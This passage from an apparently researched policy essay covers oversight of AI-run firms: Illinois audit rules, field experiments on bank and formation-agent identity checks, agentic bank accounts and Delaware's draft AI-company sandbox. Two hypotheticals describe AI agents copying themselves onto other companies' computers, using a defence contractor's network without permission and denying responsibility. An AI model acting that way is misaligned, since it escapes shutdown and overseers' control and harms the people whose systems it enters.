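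The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

The developer will therefore still choose and pay its checker, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform.

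| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| How the law or scheme limits pay | No fixed fee | Fixed fee, later higher for accuracy | Pay may not depend on the findings |
| Limit on years with one client | Three in a row | Assigned by researchers | None |
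| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | None routinely | 20% of readings | None required |

The ban on paying for results removes the most obvious way to get a favourable report, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Only a few companies are large enough to need these audits, so an auditor that specializes in them could lose much of its income with one client. But journalists and rival companies will read these reports far more closely than anyone read a textile plant's, so the auditor's reputation matters more. The Act also protects employees who report violations, and whistleblowers gave reporters some of the crucial documents about Wirecard.

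A more basic limit is that the auditor only has to check whether a large developer has a plan for managing catastrophic risks that meets the Act's requirements, and whether it follows that plan. The developer must write and publish the plan itself, so it could faithfully carry out a weak one and get a good report. TÜV similarly argued in its defence in the PIP case that it had inspected the process and not the implants.

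A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, the fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines, and the Act sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report.

The audits that SB 315 requires will not cover businesses that only use a frontier model, such as an AI-run bookkeeping firm. Many countries also exempt small private companies from ordinary financial audits. Unless a lender or a large client asks for an audit, the only outsiders who examine a small AI-run firm before it starts trading may be the bank that opens its account and the agent that registers the company.

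## What tests of banks and company-formation agents show

When a new firm applies for a bank account, the bank should find out who is behind it, and in many countries the agent that registers the company should too. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by sending thousands of emails asking to set up companies and open accounts. Many of those who replied did not ask for proper identification, and obvious warning signs had little effect on their answers.

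### Whom a bank has to identify

Know-your-customer rules cover companies as well as people. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that works against money laundering, sets the international standards, and each country puts them into its own law. A bank has to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. If a bookkeeping firm belongs to a second company, the bank has to find the person who owns that company. FATF also expects banks to check riskier clients more thoroughly, which it calls the risk-based approach. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), 150 of 213 cases of grand corruption involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

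When a bank checks who controls a company, the search always ends with a human being. Under FATF's standards, a bank that can't find anyone who owns a controlling share or otherwise controls the company should identify the senior manager instead. Since 2018, American banks have also had to identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company. These rules have no category for a firm that no human manages, so such a firm would still have to name someone. The completed form would look the same whether that person ran the firm or had merely agreed to be named.

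An AI-run firm can also pass this check honestly. Someone who owns an AI-managed bookkeeping firm and rarely checks the ledgers is still its beneficial owner, and a bank that copies the owner's passport has followed the rule. The bank then knows whom the police should contact if something goes wrong, but not whether anyone could have stopped the AI agents.

### Why an account is hard to do without

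Even an AI-run design studio that needs no licence needs somewhere to receive customers' money. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) explain in *Behavioral Institutionalism* that criminals depend on banks because large amounts of cash are bulky, conspicuous and slow to move across borders. An honest firm has the same problem, and its landlord, employees and tax authority usually expect a bank transfer.

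Trading in digital currency would limit whom the firm could deal with, and selling through a human-run partner would make the firm depend on that partner. Even at Andon Market, people opened the bank account. A bank can close an account later, so its approval matters for as long as the firm trades. This is why some proposals for controlling AI-run firms start with the banks.

### Requests for a company

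In Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2012), researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. These agents file the papers that create a company and often provide it with an address or a director. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent would need.

The researchers varied the sender's profile. The low-risk consultant came from one of eight countries with little perceived corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Another consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country that the researchers associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Because the researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, any consistent difference in the answers must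 come from the profile.

To comply with the international standard, an agent had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. Agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of all replies, and asked for no identity documents at all in 22%. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms.

| Agent's answer, as a share of emails sent | Low-risk profile | Corruption profile | Terrorism-financing profile |
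|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company without asking for identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Asked for some identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

The corruption profile got fewer replies but just as many offers that required no identification. Agents were more careful with the terrorism-financing profile, though mostly by not replying. The third row should have risen from left to right under the risk-based approach, but it fell.

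Non-responses are hard to interpret, because an agent who ignores a suspicious email has in effect screened the client. Findley and colleagues sent a follow-up to the agents that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. In the international sample, 91% did not answer that either, so caution probably wasn't why most of them had ignored the first email. But the profiles must have caused some of the non-responses, since the non-response rate was 9 percentage points higher for the corruption profile than for the low-risk one, and 13 points higher for the terrorism-financing profile.

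Other emails tested whether agents respond to rules and money. Telling agents about the FATF standard made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem. When the sender offered extra payment for confidentiality, the share of international agents asking for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. American agents seem to have taken an enforcer they knew more seriously than an international body, much as factories in Gujarat cleaned up only where the regulator was likely to act.

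### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

Findley and colleagues summarized the results as the average number of agents a client would have to approach to get one offer that didn't require identification. A higher number means better screening.

| Where the agents were | Average approaches per offer without identification |
|---|---|
| Rich, developed countries | 7.8 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
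| Tax havens | 25.2 |

In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only ten asked for certified copies. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also reports that agents in rich countries complied less than those in developing countries or tax havens. This was nearly the reverse of what most governments believed.

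Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could have enforced the standard but were unwilling to, since poorer countries managed it. The tax havens' record fits this explanation. Rich countries had pressed them to tighten their laws, and several places that regulated formation agents had almost perfect results. Many American states did not regulate these agents.

Better laws have not reliably improved practice since then. For *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 agents and compared the results with a record of how countries' laws had changed. They found no sign in their initial results that stricter rules around the world had made companies easier to trace, and agents' performance may have got worse.

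Across all profiles in the first international sample, 8.4% of emails, or about one in 12, led to an offer that required no identification. Since a client needs only one such offer, a standard that most agents follow may still stop very few determined clients.

### Requests for a bank account

Banks ought to do better than formation agents, since regulators have supervised their identity checks for decades and have fined some of them billions of dollars. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by setting up a dozen real companies around the world and emailing about 5,000 banks to ask for accounts, three times each, at least three months apart. They found the banks through SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international transfers. The emails contained no false information. Research assistants used their own names, and one of the three professors actually owned the companies.

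The researchers sent 15,563 emails and got 3,532 replies, or 22.7%. They counted a bank as compliant if it was willing to open an account and asked for photo identification of the beneficial owner. Their comparison case was a company from Australia or New Zealand whose email mentioned neither rules nor secrecy.

| What the email varied | How banks' answers changed |
|---|---|
| The company or trust came from Pakistan, as a sign of terrorism-financing risk | More silence and refusals, and fewer offers of either kind, with or without proper identification |
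| The owner insisted on secrecy | Much the same |
| The company came from a tax haven | More silence, and fewer requests for the owner's identification |
| The company came from a country with a reputation for corruption | More silence, with no other clear change |
| The email mentioned identification rules or penalties | No clear change |
| The company's revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million | No significant change |

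Banks that reacted to a risky client mostly turned it away instead of doing the closer investigation that the risk-based approach calls for. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more and much larger differences than the experiment found.

*A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) reports preliminary results from the first round, which covered about a third of the emails. Of the banks willing to open an account, 173 asked for the owner's photo identification and 328 did not. Perhaps one bank in a thousand complied with the strictest reading of FATF's standards, which also covers certified copies and documents about the company.

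Part of the problem was that, in the full experiment, about a third of the bank replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's. A bank could therefore have had a genuine passport on file without knowing who controlled the account.

The banks' first-round results by country differ somewhat from those for formation agents. Banks in rich countries refused more often and complied less often than other banks. Banks in developing countries were the most likely to offer an account without identifying the owner. About 30% of banks in tax havens replied, compared with about 18% elsewhere, perhaps because banks in tax havens are more used to foreign clients.

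The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of the published version, which accompanies *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes them as moderately responsive to risk but with small effects. The later, milder description seems fairer, because the terrorism-financing and secrecy emails did change some banks' answers.

### Banks that follow a script

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow "organizational scripts", routines that produce a standard answer to a standard request, rather than weighing profit against risk or knowingly courting criminals. Either of those approaches should have led them to favour the $30 million company over the $500,000 one. A clerk can easily learn to ask every applicant for a passport, but it is much harder to write a routine for deciding whether a consultancy in Bangladesh makes sense.

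Findley, Gullo and colleagues cite a similar complaint from FATF's president, who said in 2021 that most banks and supervisors make sure forms are filled in correctly but don't focus on the real risks. In Bromley and Powell's terms, this is means-ends decoupling, because the gatekeepers carry out identity checks that don't keep out the clients they are meant to stop.

If a bank works from a script that has no question about whether AI agents run a firm, it would not notice when they do. An AI-run firm with a complete form would get its account even if nobody supervised the agents, while a well-supervised firm with an unusual ownership structure might be turned away because it didn't fit the form. Even an honest, careful bank would then reward firms for having ordinary-looking paperwork, as the less hopeful account of legitimacy predicts.

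### What an email can test

These experiments show whether banks and formation agents ask for identification when they don't know they are being tested. This is better evidence than a survey, in which few banks would admit to breaking the rules. But the experiments don't show how many accounts the banks would have opened. According to BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds*, the first experiment involved only emails and no transactions. A bank that asked for little or no identification in its first replies might have demanded a passport before opening the account, although the researchers followed up repeatedly before they counted a bank as non-compliant.

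The tests could also overstate how carefully banks check identity, since a bank that asks for a passport may not examine it. In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) went further, though on a much smaller scale, by trying to form companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them.

The country profiles are also a crude measure of risk. Most companies in Bangladesh are not corrupt, so a bank that treated a Bangladeshi consultancy like one from New Zealand may have judged it correctly. The demand for secrecy was a clearer warning, and banks responded to it. Their weaker reaction to the corruption profile is therefore weaker evidence of poor screening than it first appears, though FATF's guidance tells banks to consider a client's country.

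More than three-quarters of the emails to banks went unanswered, so the results mostly describe banks that reply to strangers abroad. An AI-run firm would probably apply to a bank in its own country through a website, which may require every applicant to upload an identity document. What the bank does with the document would then matter more, and these experiments did not test that.

### Ownership records since the experiments

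FATF tightened its ownership standard in March 2022. Countries must now ensure that a public body holds information on who owns companies, or have an equally efficient alternative. They must also deal with nominees, people who act as directors or shareholders on someone else's behalf, for example by making them disclose whom they act for. In principle this would help with AI-run firms whose named director does nothing, but a director who lets AI agents run the company may have no other person to disclose.

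The United States has moved in the other direction. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 it exempted all companies formed in the United States and their owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out owners who are US persons.

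The exemption left in place banks' own duty to ask about ownership. The bank may therefore be the only institution that records the beneficial owner of a small AI-run company formed in the United States, and the government would have to ask the bank who the owner is. If the bank accepts the wrong name, there is no federal register to check it against.

### Accounts that AI agents can open

Since April 2026, AI agents have been able to apply for business accounts themselves, through a service from Meow, an American financial technology company. According to *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), an agent can use the service to open an account, issue cards, send money and handle invoices. Meow added company formation in May. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026), Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi, describes an agent setting up a limited liability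 company and its account in the same conversation, and suggests that each agent could run a company of its own.

These announcements are advertising, and they make the agent sound more independent than it is. Meow's press release describes agents opening accounts "on behalf of users". The venture fund Archetype tried the service and described the process in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). After a single instruction, the agent worked through the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. The Paypers' *Meow Technologies rolls out agentic banking platform for AI agents* adds that, by default, agents cannot move money on their own. Owners may be able to change that setting.

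So a human is still behind the account, and the service may be no worse than an ordinary bank at identifying that person. But the person has to do much less. Someone who opens an account by hand learns at least roughly what the business is, whereas Archetype's tester gave one instruction and approved some documents. If each agent has its own company, the same person could approve documents for 50 companies in a day. The bank would have the right person on record for every company, but that person might not know what any of them did.

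Payment firms are also developing "know your agent" checks, which rely on a digital credential that an AI agent carries and others can verify. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an approved shopping agent sign its requests so shops can distinguish it from an unknown bot. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognize the customer. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, the customer signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy, and the seller can check a purchase against it.

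| Check | Which human it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's ordinary KYC check | The beneficial owner, and in the US also one manager | Whether either follows what the agents do |
| Meow's account opening | The user who approves the verification documents | Whether the user supervises the business afterwards |
| Visa's protocol | The shopper, if the agent passes on the details | Who is in charge when the shopper is a company |
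| Google's protocol | The customer who signs the mandate | Whether a person read it before signing |

Visa and Google designed their protocols mainly for people who send an agent shopping. In those cases, a signed instruction gives the seller most of the information it needs. It gives the seller less when the customer is an AI-run company, because the company's own agent may hold the signing key. The seller would then learn which company placed the order but not whether any person knew about it.

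## How new kinds of organization get the rules changed

A bank's identity form has a space for the person who controls the company. A firm that no person controls can find somebody to name or try to get the requirement changed. Companies with unfamiliar business models have often tried to change the rules, and politicians in Delaware and Argentina now propose new types of legal entity for firms run by AI agents.

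### Four ways to become acceptable

In *Beyond Survival* (2002), Monica Zimmerman and Gerald Zeitz described four strategies a new venture can use to gain legitimacy. It can conform to existing rules, choose a place whose rules already suit it, try to change the rules where it is, or help create rules for an activity that has none. An AI-run bookkeeping firm could conform by appointing a qualified director with real power over the agents. It could also move to a state that doesn't license bookkeepers, lobby its own state to drop the licence requirement, or help write a law for a new kind of company.

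Zimmerman and Zeitz also argued, without testing it, that a venture is unlikely to survive without a minimum level of legitimacy. A firm that wants new rules may therefore struggle to last until it gets them, because meanwhile it needs customers, money and a bank account under existing rules that it fits badly.

### Growing before the law catches up

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) studies companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Tesla, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies operate where the law is unclear, grow fast to try to become too big to ban, and ask their users to pressure politicians. Pollman and Barry thought this strategy works best for well-funded companies with mass appeal, especially against state and local laws.

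When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on car-hire fleets in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders how long they might wait under the cap. The city soon shelved the plan, but it introduced a cap in 2018. A company that loses in one place can still win if a higher authority takes its side. In Austin, Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a 2016 referendum about fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature replaced the city's rules with weaker state ones, and both companies came back.

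AI-run firms could grow even faster than Uber, and an agent could draft a different letter to the legislature for each client to sign. But politicians who know how easy such letters are to produce may ignore them. Uber could also point to thousands of drivers who earned money through its app, while an AI-run bookkeeping firm would have hardly any workers to speak for it.

Clients can't defend AI-run bookkeeping if they don't know they are using it, so a firm that wants their political help has to tell them. Some firms therefore have a reason to disclose that AI does the work, even if they lose sales. Disclosure would also start the public argument about whether such firms are acceptable, before people take them for granted.

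### How the limited liability company spread

A company can also ask for a new legal form before using it. In the 1970s, the Hamilton Brothers Oil Company wanted a form that would protect all its owners from the company's debts, like a corporation, but have its profits taxed only once, like a partnership. Its advisers drafted a bill, which failed in Alaska but passed in Wyoming in 1977. Susan Pace Hamill describes this history in *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company* (1998).

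Very few businesses used the limited liability company (LLC) in the eleven years after Wyoming created it in 1977. Florida copied Wyoming's law in 1982, but nobody could be sure that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would tax an LLC as a partnership. The IRS ruled in 1988 that it would tax a Wyoming LLC that way, and by 1996 every state had an LLC law.

Wyoming could create the form, but it spread only after a federal agency accepted it. Similarly, a state that invented a new kind of company for AI agents could register as many as it liked, but it couldn't make a bank open an account for one or decide how the federal government taxes it.

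### Routes that may already be open

Some legal scholars think software can control a company under existing law. Shawn Bayern described a method in 2014 and 2015. A founder forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, which requires the company to act on the output of a particular piece of software. The founder then leaves, and the agreement stays in force even though the company has no members. Where the law would dissolve a company without members, two such companies could own each other.

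Critics objected that no court would allow this. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts can't easily undo a structure the statute permits, and that the method only has to work in one state. The method would be harder to use with a corporation. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes.

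Davis cites Lynn LoPucki's doubts about regulating such companies. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over people because they cannot be jailed. A company would also give an algorithm an identity it could use to trade and grow rich without anyone noticing that it was an algorithm.

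Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) read the law in much the same way but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, they argue that a recognized legal identity would make an AI agent "legible to law", because its actions would be traceable and victims would have somebody to sue. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, an AI company. In 2023, Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company by itself.

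Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier been more doubtful, telling a state commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, according to Government Technology. That is compatible with Nay's view, since a person could start the company and then hand it over to an agent.

Several states have taken steps toward recognizing software as a manager. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based LLCs in 2018, and in 2021 Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs, including ones that algorithms manage. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, the Marshall Islands recognizes DAOs too. These laws mostly assume a program that carries out fixed rules or counts members' votes, but an AI agent that picks its own suppliers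 has far more discretion.

### Who could form an AI company in Delaware

The most detailed proposal is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms get temporary exemptions from some rules.

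A committee with ten voting members would decide which firms to admit. Four sit on it because of their office: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission. The governor appoints four others and the Secretary of State appoints two, and each can dismiss their own appointees at will. These six appointees and the Secretary together hold seven votes, and a decision needs six. The Secretary also chairs the committee, reviews each application within ten business days and recommends an answer. The committee must decide within 30 days after an application is filed, and can extend that deadline once by up to 30 days.

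Applicants list the state rules they want to avoid. The agency in charge of a rule can veto an exemption from it, and the committee can't grant exemptions that nobody requested. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply in full.

Under the draft bill, only an organization could own an AIC during the trial. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez and TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) both say that an AIC's single owner, called the member, can be a person or an entity. Chapter 81 of the draft does define the member as an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. But that chapter is subject to chapter 80, which admits only entities to the sandbox and states that an individual is not an entity. A person who wanted an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company, which is easy to do in Delaware.

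This makes it harder for outsiders to find the people in charge. The public certificate names the member but no human behind it, and the draft forbids adding anything beyond a short list of facts. The AIC and its owner must give the name and contact details of an individual, called the member representative, to the AIC's registered agent, the local office that receives its legal papers. The application also names a human contact, but the state would keep it confidential. A customer who looks up an AIC might learn only that an LLC owns it, because Delaware doesn't make LLCs disclose their owners.

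### What the owner would risk

An AIC needs enough cash and capital for its business. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. While the AIC meets these conditions, its owner is generally not liable for what it does. The owner loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allows business outside the AIC's stated purpose that it knew or should have known about.

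Another provision might undo much of the protection. The owner must add money whenever the AIC has too little capital, and a creditor can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC with $200,000 in assets and no debts has to pay a customer $1 million in damages. It would then need more than $1.05 million in assets to have adequate capital. The draft's literal wording would let the customer demand the missing $850,000 from the owner.

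The drafters probably did not intend this, because the same draft makes the AIC's debts solely its own. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, quotes the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, as saying the reason to join the sandbox would be to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. A court would have to decide between the two provisions. Even if the customer won, they could collect only what the owner had, because the owner would itself be a company with limited liability. The owner does have to prove when it applies that it has adequate capital of its own.

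### Logs, notices and the power to stop

Some of the draft's requirements come close to requiring a human-legible form. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The owner must keep the AIC's business records, which include everything the agent receives or produces, for at least two years after the trial ends. The Secretary of State can inspect any of these records on request, but customers have no right to see them. Few human-run firms keep such complete records. But the AIC's records only have to be "retrievable in perceivable form", and a file of millions of machine-written entries would probably meet that standard.

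The draft also deals with the objection that software can't know or intend anything. A court would presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended any result an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A client who sues over a bookkeeping mistake would not have to prove what happened inside an AI model.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose its owner's name and contact details, its liability protection, the date the trial ends and how to complain. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse what it is doing. The required disclosures do not include a statement that an AI makes the decisions, though the company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC".

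The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals, and it lets AICs run their tests only with counterparties. Taken literally, this would keep out a shop like Andon Market, whose customers are individuals. An AI-run bookkeeper could serve a café that is a company without having to tell the café's waiters anything, although its mistakes could cost them their pension contributions.

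Every applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate its agent, and the committee must be satisfied with its plan for ending the test. But the draft doesn't require the applicant to demonstrate that it can terminate the agent, so an owner could sincerely swear to this and be wrong, for example if the agent had started copies of itself on another company's computers. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner has to run the business until it appoints a new one, which it must do within 30 days.

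The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC or order its dissolution on reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law, is about to, or harms the state's interests. The firm could appeal only to the committee. The draft excludes the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law. This would prevent a firm from using that law to delay its suspension, but it would also prevent anyone harmed by an AIC from using it to challenge the decision to admit the AIC.

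The public would have little information to judge those decisions by. Firms' submissions to the committee would not be public records, and the committee could choose whether to publish interim reports.

Its final report could also come after the Act expires. The sandbox would start within six months of the bill becoming law and run for 30 months, and a single test could last up to 24 months. The final report is due six months after the last test period ends, but the Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it. If the sandbox started at month six and a test ran to the end, the Act would expire at month 36 and the report would be due at month 42. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that the time limit gives legislators a full record on which to decide, but in this case legislators would have to decide without the final report.

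### The people behind the proposal

Delaware has been open about wanting the business. When legislators ordered work on the sandbox, Delaware News, the state's news service, quoted Patibanda-Sanchez telling the world's AI leaders that "Delaware is where you want to be". In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" and linked to the sandbox. Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan.

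Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of company would hugely benefit the state's revenues. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. Taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion. Spotlight Delaware puts that at about a third of the state's revenue, a larger share than Davis gives. The official who would collect these fees would also chair the committee that admits the firms.

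Norm Ai leads the partnership with the state that is developing the rules for participating companies. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the published case for the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. The Attorney General also has a seat on the committee. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reports that a new group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for that office. The advertising suggests that the industry cares who holds the office, but it is not evidence that anyone was trying to influence the bill.

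According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill by November 19. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

The plan has attracted opposition in Congress. On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer argued that the plan would help owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026) adds that he fears hidden interests are using state AI projects to shut out competitors. TechSpot reports that his investigation could lead to a federal law limiting what states may do, and that a Berkeley law professor called the liability shield too generous. Meyer's office said it was reviewing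 the letter.

A federal agency's ruling in 1988 opened the way for the LLC, but the federal government could prohibit the AIC before Delaware registers one.

### Companies without owners and companies with named ones

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go much further than Delaware. In a *Financial Times* article, he proposed a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with no need for a human shareholder, owner or director. A 2026 Argentine bill for automated companies is part of the same debate. Even if the public can't see who owns a Delaware AIC, somebody has put up capital and can lose it. If nobody owned the company, a court could seize its assets, but there would be no owner to ask for more and no one whose job was to oversee it.

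Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose nearly the opposite, an "A-corp" that AI agents run but identifiable humans own. They start from the difficulty of counting agents. In their invented example, a man lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI models, and one agent in the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and the others deny responsibility.

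The law then needs a way to identify the human behind the action, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They think it also needs a way to identify the group of agents that acts on shared goals, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty falls on whatever caused the harm. They compare punishment without thick identity to blaming the same twin no matter which one misbehaves, which does nothing to stop her sister.

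An A-corp's owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate, and the company could not legally sign a contract or spend money without it. The manager could give other agents limited permissions. Anything an agent did with the certificate would count as the company's act, and the company could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority.

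Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone defining it. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. A manager that shared control with agents pursuing other goals could lose everything, so it would check them carefully. A-corps that managed this badly would run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps would each act roughly like a single agent with stable goals, and would avoid breaking the law when the damages would exceed the gains.

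This selection argument resembles the hopeful account of legitimacy but supports a weaker conclusion. Selection favours companies that keep control of their resources, including those run by competent money launderers. Plaintiffs would also have a named company to sue, but the agents' reasons would be no easier to follow. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp with $10,000 could cause $1 million in damage and usually lose only the $10,000. They are willing to change this if experience shows that owners should pay more, which is part of the wider dispute over human liability.

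| Legal form | Who has to own it | Does the public record name a human owner? |
|---|---|---|
| An LLC set up by Bayern's method | Nobody, once the founder has left | No |
| Delaware's AIC, during the trial | One Delaware company, partnership or trust | No, only the organization that owns it |
| Milei's non-human corporation | Nobody | No |
| The A-corp | Identifiable humans | Yes |

### Drawing firms into view or lowering the bar

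Such laws would fill a gap. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing law can't work properly on agents without a way to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and ensure there is money to pay for it. Delaware's draft does something about each of these. Compared with an LLC that software secretly controls, an AIC has a label in its name, minimum capital, a stated purpose and a log that officials can read.

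But under the draft, owners can still put AI agents in charge of an ordinary LLC and get limited liability without logs, notices or inspections. The AIC adds exemptions from state rules and clearer protection against liability for what the agents do. Owners who want those benefits will apply, while owners with something to hide will probably keep using LLCs. Delaware would then be granting exemptions to get more information about firms that weren't going to hide anything. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough and governments may eventually have to require capable agents to operate through A-corps.

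The trial could also make AICs look safer than they would later be. Its first members will have volunteered for official monitoring and will know that the legislature will soon decide their future. Once anyone can form an AIC without a committee's approval, later owners may comply mostly for show, like the late adopters of executive pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning such companies would only move them offshore, out of reach of any court. This worry is reasonable for a firm that sells software for digital currency, but much less convincing for a bookkeeping firm that needs American clients and an American bank account, because a state can set conditions for firms that do business there even if they are registered elsewhere. Any other government can use the same argument to justify offering easier terms than Delaware's.

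Their list of forms that people once contested and later adopted, such as the modern corporation, leaves out those that failed. The LLC succeeded, but it was also useful to people who wanted to hide their identity, because many of the American formation agents that Findley and colleagues emailed asked for no identification.

Competition between governments has not yet produced a race to the bottom. Delaware's draft is stricter than both Bayern's method and Milei's proposal, perhaps because a state that relies on company fees has a reputation to protect. The draft's weakest point may be a clause that lets the committee make agreements with foreign regulators and admit firms authorized elsewhere to the sandbox. If Delaware made such an agreement with a country that allows ownerless companies, its own capital and ownership rules might matter less than that country's.

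## What happens when regulators and banks automate their checks

Delaware's draft bill would let officials inspect every action an AI company takes, but officials don't have time to read millions of log entries. They would probably give the log to another AI system and read its summary. Banks, tax offices and auditors have a similar reason to automate their checks, because AI-run firms can send them more applications and filings than their staff can read.

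Firms' need for acceptance ties them to human values only because people decide what to accept, either directly or through the institutions they staff. A bank clerk who reads a café's application pays taxes, may once have waited tables, and can refuse to approve something that seems wrong. An AI model might detect more than the clerk, but its training and instructions determine how closely its judgment matches what people would accept. Where the model's judgment differs from theirs, firms will adapt to the model, because they need its approval to open an account.

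### How far banks have gone

In 2026 the Swiss bank Incore tested AI agents on customer background checks. The 99% accuracy in the headline of PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* (2026) refers to extracting data from customers' documents, not to deciding which customers to accept. If that figure applies to each item of data, and a file contains 50 items with independent errors, about 40% of files would contain at least one mistake.

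FNBO, a bank in Omaha, uses AI agents to research alerts about possible fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. The bank says the agents halve the research time (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*), but that figure doesn't measure whether the bank catches more crime.

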